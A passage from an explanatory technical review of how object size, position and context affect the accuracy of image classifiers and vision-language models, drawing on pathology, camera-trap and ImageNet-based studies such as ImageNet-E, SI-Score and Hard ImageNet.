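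Ahmed and Namira (2026), in *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition*, tested this approach on 492 slides from five hospitals, holding out one hospital at a time. Slides averaged about 8,000 tiles. On slides with only isolated tumour cells, which are clusters of up to 0.2 mm or fewer than 200 cells, a typical lesion touched two tiles, or 0.025% of the average total. This is a third of the smallest ratio in the digit test. Each training set had at most 240 slides.

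Attention pooling still separated cancerous from healthy slides well. Its AUROC, the probability that a random cancerous slide scores higher than a random healthy one, was 0.942. A simpler classifier that averaged the tile vectors had an AUROC of only 0.674, where guessing would give 0.5. The two classifiers differ in more than their pooling, but a gap this large is what we would expect from dilution.

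The attention model still missed the smallest tumour deposits most often. It flagged all 76 slides with metastases over 2 mm and 60 of 62 with metastases between 0.2 and 2 mm, but only 23 of 36 with isolated tumour cells. It also wrongly flagged 28% of the healthy slides.

Dilution probably doesn't explain most of the remaining errors. Ahmed and Namira kept only the 5% of tiles with the highest attention weights, which still included 77% of the lesions on slides with isolated tumour cells. If the other tiles had been diluting the evidence, removing them should have raised the AUROC noticeably, but it only rose from 0.942 to 0.943. Those tiles apparently already had too little weight to affect the result much.

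*BagShift* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when evidence is missing altogether. For one slide with 1,026 tissue patches, 12 of which contained tumour, the model put the probability of cancer at 0.73. The probability was the same with 128 patches from across the slide, one of which contained tumour, but fell to 0.28 with 128 neighbouring patches that contained none. The share of tumour patches was similar in the first two cases (1.2% and 0.8%), so an average across patches would also have changed little between them.

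Even with every patch available, the model flagged only 63.7% of the slides with small metastases, although its AUROC for these slides against healthy ones was 0.985. The slides with small metastases usually scored higher than healthy ones, but often not above the fixed threshold of 0.5. Either dilution or a badly placed threshold could produce this pattern.

How a system combines several regions of a slide also matters. Yuan and colleagues compared averaging separate predictions for small regions with pooling all the regions' patches before making one prediction. Pooling the patches raised balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on cancerous and healthy slides, by 18.8 points. When only one region contains tumour, averaging the predictions dilutes the tumour's signal a second time. The AUROC hardly changed, so most of the gain again came from scores crossing the threshold.

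A tiny lesion can also be hard to classify for reasons other than its size. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied abnormal growths that are not yet cancer. These lesions covered a median of 0.17% of the slide, and in 60–73% of the slides none of the 16 patches with the most attention lay inside the lesion. When they gave the model only the patches from the lesion, which rules out dilution by the rest of the slide, it became better at telling atypical from benign tissue but not at three finer distinctions.

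Training a separate classifier on labelled lesions for each of the four distinctions improved performance on all of them, but finding the lesion accounted for only about a quarter of the total gain. For one of these distinctions, accuracy rose from 2.5× to 10× magnification, but magnifications above the model's 20× brought no further improvement, so magnification was not the obstacle. Dilution did have some effect, since one type of lesion changed the output less when the slide contained more benign tissue.

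### Animals far from the camera

The same problem occurs in ordinary photographs taken by camera traps, which photograph wildlife automatically. *Weakly Supervised Faster-RCNN+FPN to classify animals in camera trap images* (2022) shows a running rat that covers 0.17% of the picture, the same share as the typical breast lesion. The rat measures 122 by 110 pixels in the original file, and it was recognised by a system that locates animals before classifying them.

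An ordinary ImageNet classifier would receive much less detail. The rat's size and its share of the image imply that the photo has about 8 million pixels. If the photo's aspect ratio is 4:3, resizing the shorter side to 256 pixels leaves the rat about 13 pixels wide, which is narrower than one 16-pixel token. Only a crop from the original file could recover the detail.

It is now common to locate the animal and crop the photo around it before classification. *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024) compared cropping with classifying whole photos on a very large collection. Cropping improved the macro-average F1, an accuracy measure that gives every species equal weight, by around 25%. Cropping can counter lost detail, dilution and unfamiliar size at once, and it also removes most of the background, so the gain does not show which of these effects mattered most.

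Two systems from late 2026 locate animals in a photo before classifying them. The one in *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), for British wildlife, searches a version of the photo 1,280 pixels wide, far larger than the usual classifier input, and passes each animal to a separate classifier. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports 90.1% accuracy for a similar system on photos from collections not used in training. The detector missed the animal in only 1.6% of the images, so most of the errors came from misidentifying animals it had found.

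## Why objects that are too large are misclassified, and how accuracy varies across sizes

An object is too large in a picture if a classifier gets it wrong there but would get it right in a wider view of the same scene. A wider view makes the object smaller, but it also adds whatever the tighter picture left out, so "too large" covers three different problems:

- **The object fills the frame but is whole.** Nothing is missing, but the object spans more pixels and more tokens than the network is used to.
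- **The frame cuts the object.** Only a part of it shows.
- **The surroundings are gone.** The object alone doesn't settle its class, and the things that would settle it lie outside the picture.

An experimenter can tell these causes apart by changing the picture. Shrinking it and placing it on a larger grey canvas can help only in the first case, because this makes the object smaller without restoring anything outside the original frame. A wider photo with everything except the object painted grey should also help in the second case. If only the unaltered wider photo helps, the error came from the missing surroundings.

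A close-up of brown fur belongs to the second case. Shrinking it produces a small patch of brown fur, which still fits many of ImageNet's dog breeds, whereas the whole dog on a grey canvas would rule most of them out. (A close-up of a zebra may cause no trouble at all, since few other animals have stripes like that.)

ImageNet has a class for car wheels and several classes for cars, so a picture of a wheel that reaches all four edges could be labeled "car wheel" or "sports car". Under the first label, the picture shows a whole object that fills the frame, but under the second it shows an object cut off by the frame. A prediction of "car wheel" then counts as an error even though it is a fair description of the picture.

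An image filled with fabric usually belongs to the third case. ImageNet has classes for both shower curtains and theater curtains, and folds of red cloth could be either. Seeing the whole curtain on a grey canvas might not be enough to tell which it is, but seeing a bathtub or a stage would be. The cases can overlap, though, because such a close view probably also cuts off the hem and the rings.

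### How a large object misleads a network

The filters of a convolutional network respond to patterns of a fixed size in pixels. If a dog's eye grows from 10 pixels to 40, a filter that covered the whole eye now covers only part of it, and the network has to recognise the eye from different responses. It learns to do this only for the range of sizes in its training images.

For ordinary ImageNet classifiers, that range extends to large sizes, because the random resized crop makes most objects larger in training than in testing. A whole object that fills the frame should therefore be a minor problem for them. Random crops also cut off parts of many objects, so these networks are also trained on partial views. But that training can't help if the part that distinguishes two classes is outside the frame.

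A close-up keeps an object's texture but loses its outline, and many classifiers rely heavily on texture. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) tested this reliance in *3DB*, using software that renders 3D models of everyday objects in realistic scenes. They covered objects such as a teapot and a hammer with the skins of seven animals and showed them to a ResNet-18. On pictures that the network had previously classified correctly, accuracy fell by 90–95%, and the answers followed the skin more often than the shape. These pictures still showed the outline, so when a close-up removes it, the classifier has even less evidence to set against a texture that resembles another class.

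Accuracy also depends on which part of the object is in view. The same network classified a coffee mug less accurately when the inside of the mug was visible. Leclerc and colleagues suspected that the network associated the inside of a mug with coffee, so they rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network's answer stayed the same across all mixtures for only 20.7% of the viewpoints. Coffee made "coffee mug" most likely, while adding water shifted the answers towards "bucket" and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". The network identifies a mug partly by its contents, and a picture that leaves out such a cue creates the third case.

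A network can lose an object's outline even when the picture shows the whole object. If the object grows while the receptive field stays the same, each cell of the final grid uses information from a smaller fraction of the object, much as in the hidden-digit networks with the smallest receptive field. Vision transformers should have less trouble with large objects, because each token can use information from all the others.

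### CLIP's preference for a middle scale

Chickering, Li and Chen (2025) argue in *QLIP* that CLIP recognises objects best at a middle scale, a tendency they call "mesoscopic bias". They illustrate it with three pictures of an elephant at different sizes. In the first, the elephant fits into a single patch and could equally be a horse or a buffalo. In the last, it is so close that CLIP may misclassify it. They argue that CLIP is most likely to recognise the elephant in the middle picture because it learned from images at one fixed scale, and few people would caption the first picture "elephant". They add that the real bias is less extreme than this example.

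Their measurement is more limited than the example suggests. The version of CLIP they used takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into 14-pixel patches, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. CLIP normally adds a code to each token that marks its position, and these codes don't fit other image sizes. Chickering and colleagues set the codes to zero, ran the same image through CLIP at $N$ by $N$ pixels and at 336 by 336, and compared the two vectors with which CLIP summarises the image:

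$$C_N = \cos(E_N, E_{336})$$

The similarity, averaged over the images in V\*, fell as the image size moved away from 336 pixels. V\* is a set of questions about small details in high-resolution photos.

This shows that CLIP's summary depends on scale, but not that the middle scale is best. The similarity peaks at 336 pixels, where it is 1 by definition, because the formula compares the image with itself. The formula also measures how much the vector changes, and a changed vector can still lead to the right class. Resizing the whole image also changes the number of tokens, from 576 at 336 pixels to 2,304 at 672. Bruce's tests of vision transformers suggest that extra tokens are themselves harmful, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the object's scale.

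Chickering and colleagues also wrote software to address the problem. It merges neighbouring patches where the picture is plain and shrinks each merged area to the size of one patch, so plain areas use fewer tokens than detailed ones. A small added network supplies position codes for any image size. With both changes, and no retraining of CLIP or the language model, the larger version of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 improved from 45.0% to 58.6% on V\*, and the smaller version improved from 42.4% to 53.4%. On MM-Bench, a more general test, the smaller version fell from 62.5% to 59.7%. Because V\* tests small details, these gains support the claim that CLIP has trouble with things below its preferred scale. The evidence that it also has trouble with things above that scale is mostly the elephant example.

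### The same animal at four sizes

Photographs of large and small objects differ in many other ways, so the cleanest test takes one picture and changes only the size of the object. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *ImageNet-E* with 4,352 ImageNet photos of animals from 373 classes. Their software cuts out the animal along a hand-annotated outline, fills the hole with invented background, and puts the animal back at a different size. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, then blends the animal into the background.

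Each animal appears at 5%, 8% and 10% of the image's pixels and at "Full", the largest size that keeps the whole body in the picture. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for six of the models. Its third column shows how processing a photo with the diffusion model affects accuracy when no deliberate change is made.

| Model | Original | Processed only | Full | 10% | 8% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
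| ResNet-50 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 85.4 | 82.2 | 71.4 |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 95.4 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.4 | 89.1 | 80.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B (newer convolutional network) | 96.4 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 94.2 | 93.1 | 87.0 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 80.0 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 54.7 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 93.7 | 91.5 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 81.0 | 70.4 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 82.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 68.0 | 56.5 |

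Accuracy falls steeply when objects are very small but hardly at all when they are very large. Across the 14 standard classifiers that Li and colleagues tested, the average loss is 17.3 points when the object covers 5% of the pixels but only 1.8 points at "Full". Processing alone lowers accuracy by 1.3 points, so perhaps half a point of the loss at "Full" comes from the object's size. This comparison is rough because the processing-only images went through more steps of the diffusion model and had no invented background. The small loss at "Full" fits the expectation that training with enlarged crops prepares a classifier for large objects.

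Two models in the table do lose accuracy at "Full". The fine-tuned CLIP loses 9.1 points, about as much as at 10% of the pixels, so its accuracy falls at both ends. Zero-shot CLIP loses only 3.3 points at "Full", less than it loses from processing alone. A preference for middle scales from CLIP's original training should have hurt the zero-shot version too, so the fine-tuning is a likelier cause. The other model is a ResNet-50 trained on images with small, deliberately misleading changes, which loses 4.9 points at "Full" and only 0.7 from processing.

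Li and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on restyled images, which push a network to rely on shape instead of texture. It lost 1.7 points at "Full", compared with 2.7 for the standard ResNet-50, but 24.2 points at 5%, compared with 21.3. They conclude that texture matters for recognising small objects. The results may also mean that shape helps with large ones. That would make sense for whole animals, whose outline is still in the picture, but a difference of one point is weak evidence.

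How much of the picture an animal covers at "Full" depends on its shape. A curled-up dog can cover most of the picture without being cropped, while a snake stretched from corner to corner covers little of it. Some of the animals already filled much of the original photo, so "Full" hardly changed their size. Since every animal stays whole, the test covers only the first of the three cases.

### Pasted objects from 1% to 100% of the image

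In *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) covered a wider range of sizes with a simpler method. They took photographs of 614 objects in 62 ImageNet classes, cut the objects out, and pasted each one, upright and centred, onto two uncluttered nature backgrounds. The object sizes ranged from 1% to 100% of the image area in steps of one percentage point.

Yung and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s that differed in one component and found that which network was more accurate depended on the size of the object. One network used batch normalisation, which at test time rescales features with averages collected during training. The other used group normalisation, which computes its averages from the image being classified. Group normalisation was more accurate on smaller objects, and batch normalisation was more accurate once the object took up at least 40% of the image. Yung and colleagues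 don't explain why, but they point out that most objects in practice take up less than 40%, which favours group normalisation.

More training data makes accuracy more uniform across object sizes. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, which introduced these images, showed this by comparing networks that had first trained on different numbers of pictures from ImageNet-21k. Accuracy improved most for small objects, those covering 10–20% of the pixels, which had the most room to improve.

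The researchers also removed any object that was partly hidden or cut off in its original photo, and kept a test image only if it contained at least 95% of the object. Using 614 objects, two backgrounds and 100 sizes would give 122,800 images, but the set has 92,884. The missing quarter are probably mostly long or irregular objects at large sizes, which would make the objects shown at the largest sizes more compact than those shown at the smallest.

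### Rendered objects and the sizes a network has learned

Rendering gives an experimenter the most control, because the computer draws the object and the scene from scratch. Leclerc and colleagues found that accuracy depended strongly on how far the camera zoomed in, but that the effect varied with the object and background. For instance, the network usually recognised an orange at twofold zoom but failed at the same zoom in a sunlit mountain landscape. A single curve of accuracy against size would hide such failures by averaging across objects and backgrounds.

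In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) further trained eleven pretrained models, including CLIP, on rendered objects from 54 categories, all at one standard size. They then tested the models on new objects from the same categories at other sizes. Accuracy dropped by an average of 22.7 points when they had trained only a final classifier and 20.2 points when they had adjusted the whole model. Moving the object to a different place lowered accuracy by only about 6 points. The averages combine sizes above and below the standard one, so they don't show whether larger or smaller sizes reduced accuracy more.

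Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that ordinary training prepares networks for changes in position because shifting an image imitates them well. Cropping and enlarging a photo imitates a change in object size poorly because it enlarges the background too, so a larger object against an unchanged background is new to the network. Adding varied sizes to the training images helped, but a considerable gap remained even when object size varied in half of the images.

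The direction of the size change between training and testing matters in *PUG* (2023), a collection of image sets that researchers at Meta rendered with a video-game engine. One set shows 70 kinds of animals at three sizes, the largest 1.86 times the smallest. A ResNet-50 trained only on medium-sized animals also recognised small and large ones well, but one trained only on small animals did worse on medium and large ones. An object can therefore be too large for a network that has learned only from smaller ones, even when the whole object is in view.

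Another set in *PUG* shows 151 ImageNet classes at seven sizes. Averaged over the sizes, a ResNet-50 reached 35.7% accuracy, compared with 81.5% on ImageNet's validation images. The larger of the CLIP models reached 50.6%, compared with 72.8%. These gaps are too large for object size alone to explain. The 3D models vary in quality, and changes in lighting or texture in the same set lowered accuracy even further.

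Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found another sign that networks learn particular sizes. They shrank ImageNet photos, placed them inside a larger frame, then shifted or enlarged them by a single pixel. For photos about 220 pixels wide, close to the networks' intended input size, this changed the top answer roughly 10% of the time. For photos about 100 pixels wide, the top answer changed about 30% of the time in modern networks. *Lost in Translation* (2024) found that newer networks still handle small, realistic changes to an image poorly.

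This test measures stability rather than accuracy, and it only shrinks the photos. But Azulay and Weiss attribute the problem to photographers' habits, which also affect what counts as too large. Almost all of ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers show the dog's face in close-up at the centre, so for this class it is the distant view of a whole dog that is unusual.

A further experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten categories, to compare a ResNet-50 trained on randomly shrunken images with another trained on randomly enlarged and cropped ones. Each kind of training made predictions more stable mainly within the range of sizes it covered. Training on small objects therefore did little to keep predictions stable when the size of large objects changed, and vice versa.

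### Size tests on vision-language models

Tests of newer models focus on small objects. *CIVET* (2025) compared vision-language models on objects at regular size and at a quarter of that size, and accuracy was lower for the smaller objects in most cases. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) looks for the smallest text that seven current models can read. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) tests 26 models from the QwenVL and InternVL families at several image sizes, but it resizes the whole image. This keeps the object's share of the picture the same, so it can't cut off part of the object or remove its surroundings.

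*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) offers limited evidence about large objects by relating an object's size to whether a model answers correctly. On the task about the object itself, a one-standard-deviation increase in size was associated with 31% lower odds of a correct answer for LLaVA but 17% higher odds for InternVL. On the task about the scene, larger objects were associated with better answers for both models. These comparisons are between different objects, and large things may be harder or easier to name for reasons unrelated to their size in the picture. Still, the opposite results on the object task suggest that vision-language models may not all respond to large objects in the same way.

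### What edited and rendered images can show about photographs

An edited picture can show that size causes an error, because the classifier gives a different answer when the same animal appears at a different size in much the same scene. Unedited photographs show this less directly, because a distant animal is usually also blurrier and surrounded by more things, and either could explain the mistake.

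However, enlarging a dog with software differs from photographing it up close. Software adds no detail, whereas a photographer who steps closer captures individual hairs, changes the perspective and often blurs the background. The small loss at "Full" in the animal test therefore comes from enlarging a whole animal, and real close-ups could be easier or harder to classify.

The accuracy levels don't carry over to photographs either. On a plain white background and in an easy pose, Leclerc and colleagues' ResNet-18 recognised their 3D bowl only 17.5% of the time, although it scored 84% on ImageNet's photos of bowls. It did better on the 3D banana (96.8%) than on photos of bananas (82%). One 3D model is a poor sample of all bowls. Yung and colleagues therefore compare classifiers on their pasted images and put less weight on the absolute numbers.

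Individual failures carry over better from renderings to photographs. For each of several objects, Leclerc and colleagues selected five rendered scenes that the network classified correctly and five that it misclassified, then rebuilt them in a real room and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement was higher for objects such as the bowl and the mug than for metallic ones such as the hammer and the drill, whose reflections are hard to render.

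## When the labelled object is only a minor part of the scene

Edited and rendered test pictures usually contain one object worth naming. Ordinary photographs often contain several, and the label may belong to one that few viewers would pick out. An *ancillary object* is a target that is present but is not what a viewer would call the main subject of the picture. Many ancillary objects are also small, which makes the two conditions easy to confuse, but an object can have either property without the other:

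| | Target is the main subject | Target is ancillary |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | A lone ant on a bare wall | Sunglasses on a person |
| **Large** | A dog's portrait that fills the frame | A bed with a dog lying on it |

Cropping each picture around the target and enlarging the crop should help with the ant, which gains pixels and a larger share of the picture. It should help with the sunglasses for the same reasons, and also because the crop leaves out most of the person's clothes, for which ImageNet has many classes. It should do little for the bed, because a crop around the bed still contains the dog. A crop of one empty corner of the bed would remove the dog, but it might show only quilt, which is a class of its own. Cropping would not help with the portrait.

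If zooming in corrects the label for the sunglasses, the original error could have come from their small size or from competition with the clothes. The bed is a better test of competition because it is already large.

### How often people would choose a different main object

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) measured how often an ImageNet label differs from what people see as the main object. The study used 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. The candidate labels for each image were its original label and the top five predictions of ten classifiers. Crowd workers first discarded the candidates that did not fit. Other workers then chose one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one.

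More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these (30% of these and 6.5% of the whole sample), most workers chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label.

The 6.5% probably understates how common ancillary targets are. The workers could choose only among ImageNet classes, which include sunglasses but not "person", so sunglasses could count as the main object of a portrait. But the workers also treated a car and its wheel as separate objects, so some of the 650 disagreements may only be about whether to name the whole or its part.

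Top-1 accuracy was roughly 10 percentage points lower on images with several objects than on the rest. When Tsipras and colleagues counted the label of any object in the image as correct, the difference almost disappeared. Most of the additional errors therefore seem to be correct labels for another object in the image.

### Whether naming another object is a mistake

There is a good argument that a model is not at fault for such an error:

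1. The label names something in the picture.
2. The picture also shows other classes from the list.
3. Nothing tells the model which of them is wanted.
4. Naming one of the others is therefore not misrecognition.

The label usually names something in the picture. When Kisel and colleagues relabelled 625 ImageNet classes, their annotators kept the original label, alone or with others, for 86% of the images. They found more than one listed class in 38%. In 34%, they kept the original label and found at least one other listed class. The study left out most of the wildlife classes, so that share could be different for all of ImageNet.

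A classifier trained on ImageNet may learn from the training labels which object is likely to be the labelled one, even though the picture itself doesn't indicate this. On the 650 images where people preferred another main object, Tsipras and colleagues found that classifiers still predicted the ImageNet label far more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random. For example, photographs of the pickelhaube, a spiked Prussian helmet, often also show a military uniform, which is larger and which people tend to see as the main object.

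A classifier can work out the likely label from how often the two appear together. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the training pictures labelled "pickelhaube" also show a uniform, and that 2% of those labelled "military uniform" also show a pickelhaube. If the two classes have equally many pictures, the odds for a picture that shows both are

$$\frac{P(\text{pickelhaube}\mid\text{both})}{P(\text{uniform}\mid\text{both})} = \frac{0.60}{0.02} = 30$$

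The best answer is then "pickelhaube", no matter how prominent the uniform is. This knowledge is about how ImageNet was collected, so it may not help on other datasets. A model that has not learned ImageNet's labels lacks this knowledge, so the argument applies better to zero-shot classifiers.

For vision-language models, the prompt can also point to the wrong object. In their closed-world prompt, Kisel and colleagues ask for the main object, which is the wrong one whenever the labelled object is a minor part of the scene. In one of their pictures, the dominant object is a lens, which is not on the list of allowed labels, so no allowed answer describes the picture well.

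The photograph of a window screen and a plant pot illustrates the argument. The relabelling lists both objects, so the first two premises hold. The prompt asked for a main object, and Qwen3-VL's answer, "window box (for plants)", is a reasonable description of one.

That looks like a selection error, but the answer alone doesn't show that Qwen3-VL can recognise the screen. Asking the model whether the photograph contains a window screen, and asking the same about similar windows without one, could test this. If it answers both correctly, it recognised the screen but named the plants instead. If it can't find the screen, "plant pot" is still true, but the model would have missed the screen even without the plants.

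### What happens when the question names the target

A model that names another object in the image may still have recognised the labelled one. It may also have been unable to, and some models fail even when the question names the labelled object.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contained a fire hydrant. For each kind of object, GPT-4 listed things that often appear alongside it, and an object detector ranked the pictures by how clearly they showed each of those things. They then compared the models' answers for pictures at the two ends of each ranking, using three wordings of the question.

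The test datasets included COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with annotations for 80 kinds of object. GPT-4o-mini detected an object in 88.0% of the COCO pictures that showed it with something it usually appears with, and in 67.6% of those where that companion was missing. Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse.

These questions don't require a choice between objects, so a "no" can't be explained just by the model choosing another object. The 20-point drop is harder to interpret. For every kind of object, Hosseini and colleagues report the companion with the largest effect, and picking the largest of many noisy differences tends to exaggerate it, though they did find larger effects than a random ranking would produce. Pictures without the usual companion may also show the object at an odd angle or a smaller size.

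The study found significant effects in all five models it tested, including the older GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when the new prompt included a warning about the misleading companion object.

### How the scores compete

To turn the similarities between an image and the class names into probabilities, CLIP multiplies them by a constant $\tau$, about 100 in the released models, and applies a softmax:

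$$p_c = \frac{\exp(\tau\cos(v,t_c))}{\sum_k \exp(\tau\cos(v,t_k))}$$

where $v$ is the image vector and $t_c$ the text vector for class $c$. Suppose only two classes are in play, with similarities of 0.27 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cup". The multiplied scores differ by 2, which gives the dog 88% and the cup 12%. With similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, the cup gets less than 1%. The softmax thus turns a narrow lead into what looks like near-certainty that the cup isn't there.

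Minor objects cause the most trouble when the task is to label every object in a picture. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, tested zero-shot CLIP on COCO. They measured mean average precision, which is how consistently the pictures that contain a class score above those that don't, averaged over the classes. CLIP scored 36.9%, although Chen and colleagues had estimated that it should reach 65.8% based on how often its top answer was correct. This gap shows that CLIP was much better at naming one object than at finding the rest. A ResNet-101 fine-tuned for the task scored 78.5%.

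They attribute this to a bias towards the most prominent object. But the softmax alone may explain part of the gap, because it makes a cup's probability depend on what else is in the picture. A blurry cup on an empty table can therefore rank above a clear cup next to a large dog. Their remedy begins by running CLIP on random crops and keeping high scores from any of them, which gives the cup a chance to appear without the dog.

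### How one vector comes to represent the dominant object

Even without a softmax, the objects have to share the image vector. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, work out where the vector for a picture of two objects should lie if it is to be close to both objects and far from everything else. Under their assumptions, the best place is the sum of the two single-object vectors, rescaled to length 1:

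$$v(x,y) = \frac{v(x)+v(y)}{\lVert v(x)+v(y)\rVert}$$

If the two vectors are perpendicular and have equal weight, the combined vector has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ to each of them. With $k$ such vectors, one per object, the similarity falls to $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.5 for four objects and 0.35 for eight. If one of two objects has three times the weight of the other, the similarity is 0.95 for the dominant object and only 0.32 for the minor one.

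Real CLIP vectors show a similar decline. Kang and colleagues found that the similarity between COCO pictures and the names of the objects in them fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, the names were no closer to the picture than to images of random noise. Classification is still possible, since CLIP only has to rank "cup" above the names of absent things. Objects also tend to be smaller in pictures that contain more of them, so the decline is not due to number alone.

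In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of size with rendered scenes, so they could control how large each object was. In one test, a picture contained one large object and three small ones. They compared its image vector with those of pictures that each showed a single object, and recorded which was closest.

CLIP picked the large object in 60–87% of cases, depending on the version, compared with the 25% expected if it treated all four objects equally. The figures for the four objects add up to 100%, so they show which object CLIP picked, not how often it found any of them. On real COCO pictures the bias was weaker, with the large object picked in 37–44% of cases. When the researchers used object names instead of single-object pictures, which is closer to zero-shot classification, the figure was 45–51%.

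One of the tested models, SigLIP, is trained to score each image-text pair separately instead of through a softmax over many pairs. It still picked the large object in 78% of the rendered scenes and 47% of the COCO pictures in the test with names, so the softmax can't be the whole explanation.

Abbasi and colleagues attribute the bias to larger objects having more tokens. CLIP's vision transformer has a *class token*, an extra token that gathers information from the others and supplies the image vector. Larger objects received more of its attention in total, which would happen even if every token received the same amount. This resembles the dilution that affects small objects under average pooling. Training may add to the bias, because captions tend to mention larger objects earlier and CLIP's text encoder gives the first-mentioned object the most weight.

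Position matters as well. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, used photographs of an object on, beside or under a table or chair. CLIP had to choose between the name of the object, the name of the furniture, both names, and an unrelated answer. "Both" was always correct. They treated objects on the furniture as central and all others as off-centre. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of their 17 models:

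| Model | Central | Off-centre |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 |
| SigLIP, 512-pixel images | 97.1 | 69.6 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 |
| EVA-02 CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 88.6 | 35.1 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 65.7 | 10.5 |

Every model was less accurate when the object was off-centre, by 17.5 to 56 points. Random guessing would score 25%, so the last model, at 10.5%, was consistently picking a wrong answer. In Chew and colleagues' example, CLIP scored "a chair" higher than "a pot and a chair" after the pot was moved away from the centre.

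An object under a chair is also partly hidden and often in shadow, so this comparison doesn't isolate position. For a stricter test, the researchers pasted a single object, measuring one, three or five tokens per side, onto a textured background, either in the middle or near the edge. Accuracy rose with object size but stayed lower near the edge. These pictures had no second object to choose, so an off-centre position can hurt recognition by itself.

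Chew and colleagues found that much of the loss occurs when the class token gathers information from the other tokens. In one photograph, the class token attended mainly to a table, while other tokens still attended to a bottle and a wall socket. When they moved a dog from the centre of another picture to the edge, "dog" disappeared from the concepts that best explained the image vector.

It reappeared after they drew a red mark around the dog. Automatically drawn red boxes raised off-centre accuracy for the EVA-02 model in the table from 35.1% to 69.0%, although they neither enlarged the object nor removed anything around it. For those pictures, CLIP's encoder could evidently extract enough to identify the object. But the boxes do not help reliably, since they lowered the off-centre accuracy of OpenAI's smaller CLIP by 10 points.

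The image vector itself also retains some information about minor objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes linear classifiers trained to predict the attributes of individual objects from CLIP's vectors for rendered scenes. Their accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, which was still well above chance. Comparing the vector with a class name can therefore miss information that another method could extract.

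### Right answers inferred from the setting

A minor object's surroundings can also help a classifier, because they often indicate what the object is. The classifier may then give the right label without having recognised the object.

In *Hard ImageNet* (2022), Moayeri, Singla and Feizi studied 15 classes for which classifiers seemed likely to rely on something other than the labelled object, including balance beam, sunglasses, snorkel, ski, seat belt and hockey puck. They selected the classes using earlier human judgements about one ResNet-50. For every ImageNet class, people had looked at the five internal features that contributed most to the score and judged whether each responded to the object itself or to something else. For these 15 classes, they judged that all five responded to something else.

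Most of the objects are small and off-centre. Standard resizing and central cropping remove large parts of many of them, and sometimes the whole object. When the whole object is gone, a classifier can only get the label right by inferring it from what remains in the picture.

Moayeri and colleagues outlined the labelled object in each picture, then painted it grey, covered it with a grey box, or covered it with a piece of the neighbouring background. With each method, a small DeiT choosing among all 1,000 classes still gave the original label more than half the time. The rate was several times lower for a comparison set of more typical classes.

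A classifier must always choose one of its classes. ImageNet has no "gymnast" class, so "balance beam" may still be the best guess for a picture of a gymnast in mid-routine after the beam is painted out. The test shows that the setting is enough to produce the answer, but not that the classifier ignores the beam when it is there.

Two other results partly address this objection, because the object stayed in the picture. Adding noise to the background often reduced accuracy more than adding noise to the object. Accuracy was also lower when the object's usual setting was missing, as in pictures of skis without snow or skiers.

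Reliance on the background is hard to train away. Moayeri and colleagues fitted new final layers to distinguish only the 15 classes. The ResNet-50 version scored 94.3% on intact pictures and 67.4% when neighbouring background covered the objects, where guessing would give about 7%. They then retrained the final layer with noise on the backgrounds and an equal mix of pictures with strong and weak cues. The score with hidden objects fell to 63.9%, which is an improvement because it means the model relied less on the background, but accuracy on intact pictures also fell, to 91.3%. The DeiT did better, with scores falling 3.3 points with hidden objects and only 0.3 points on intact pictures.

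Vision-language models also infer objects that aren't there. In tests by Hosseini and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini reported absent objects 26 times as often when the objects that usually appear with them were in the picture. A photograph relabelled by Kisel and colleagues may show the same error in classification. Its labels are T-shirt, sunglasses and bubble. Of the seven models whose answers they list, three classified it as "scuba diver", three as "snorkel" and only one as "sunglasses". The bubbles may have suggested a diving scene.

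Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, examined how this reliance on the setting changes with the object's size and position. They removed the labelled objects from validation images and filled the holes with generated background. Classifiers were more likely to keep their original answer for classes with smaller and less central objects, though the correlation was weak. Balance beam is the ImageNet class with the smallest objects, on average, relative to the picture.

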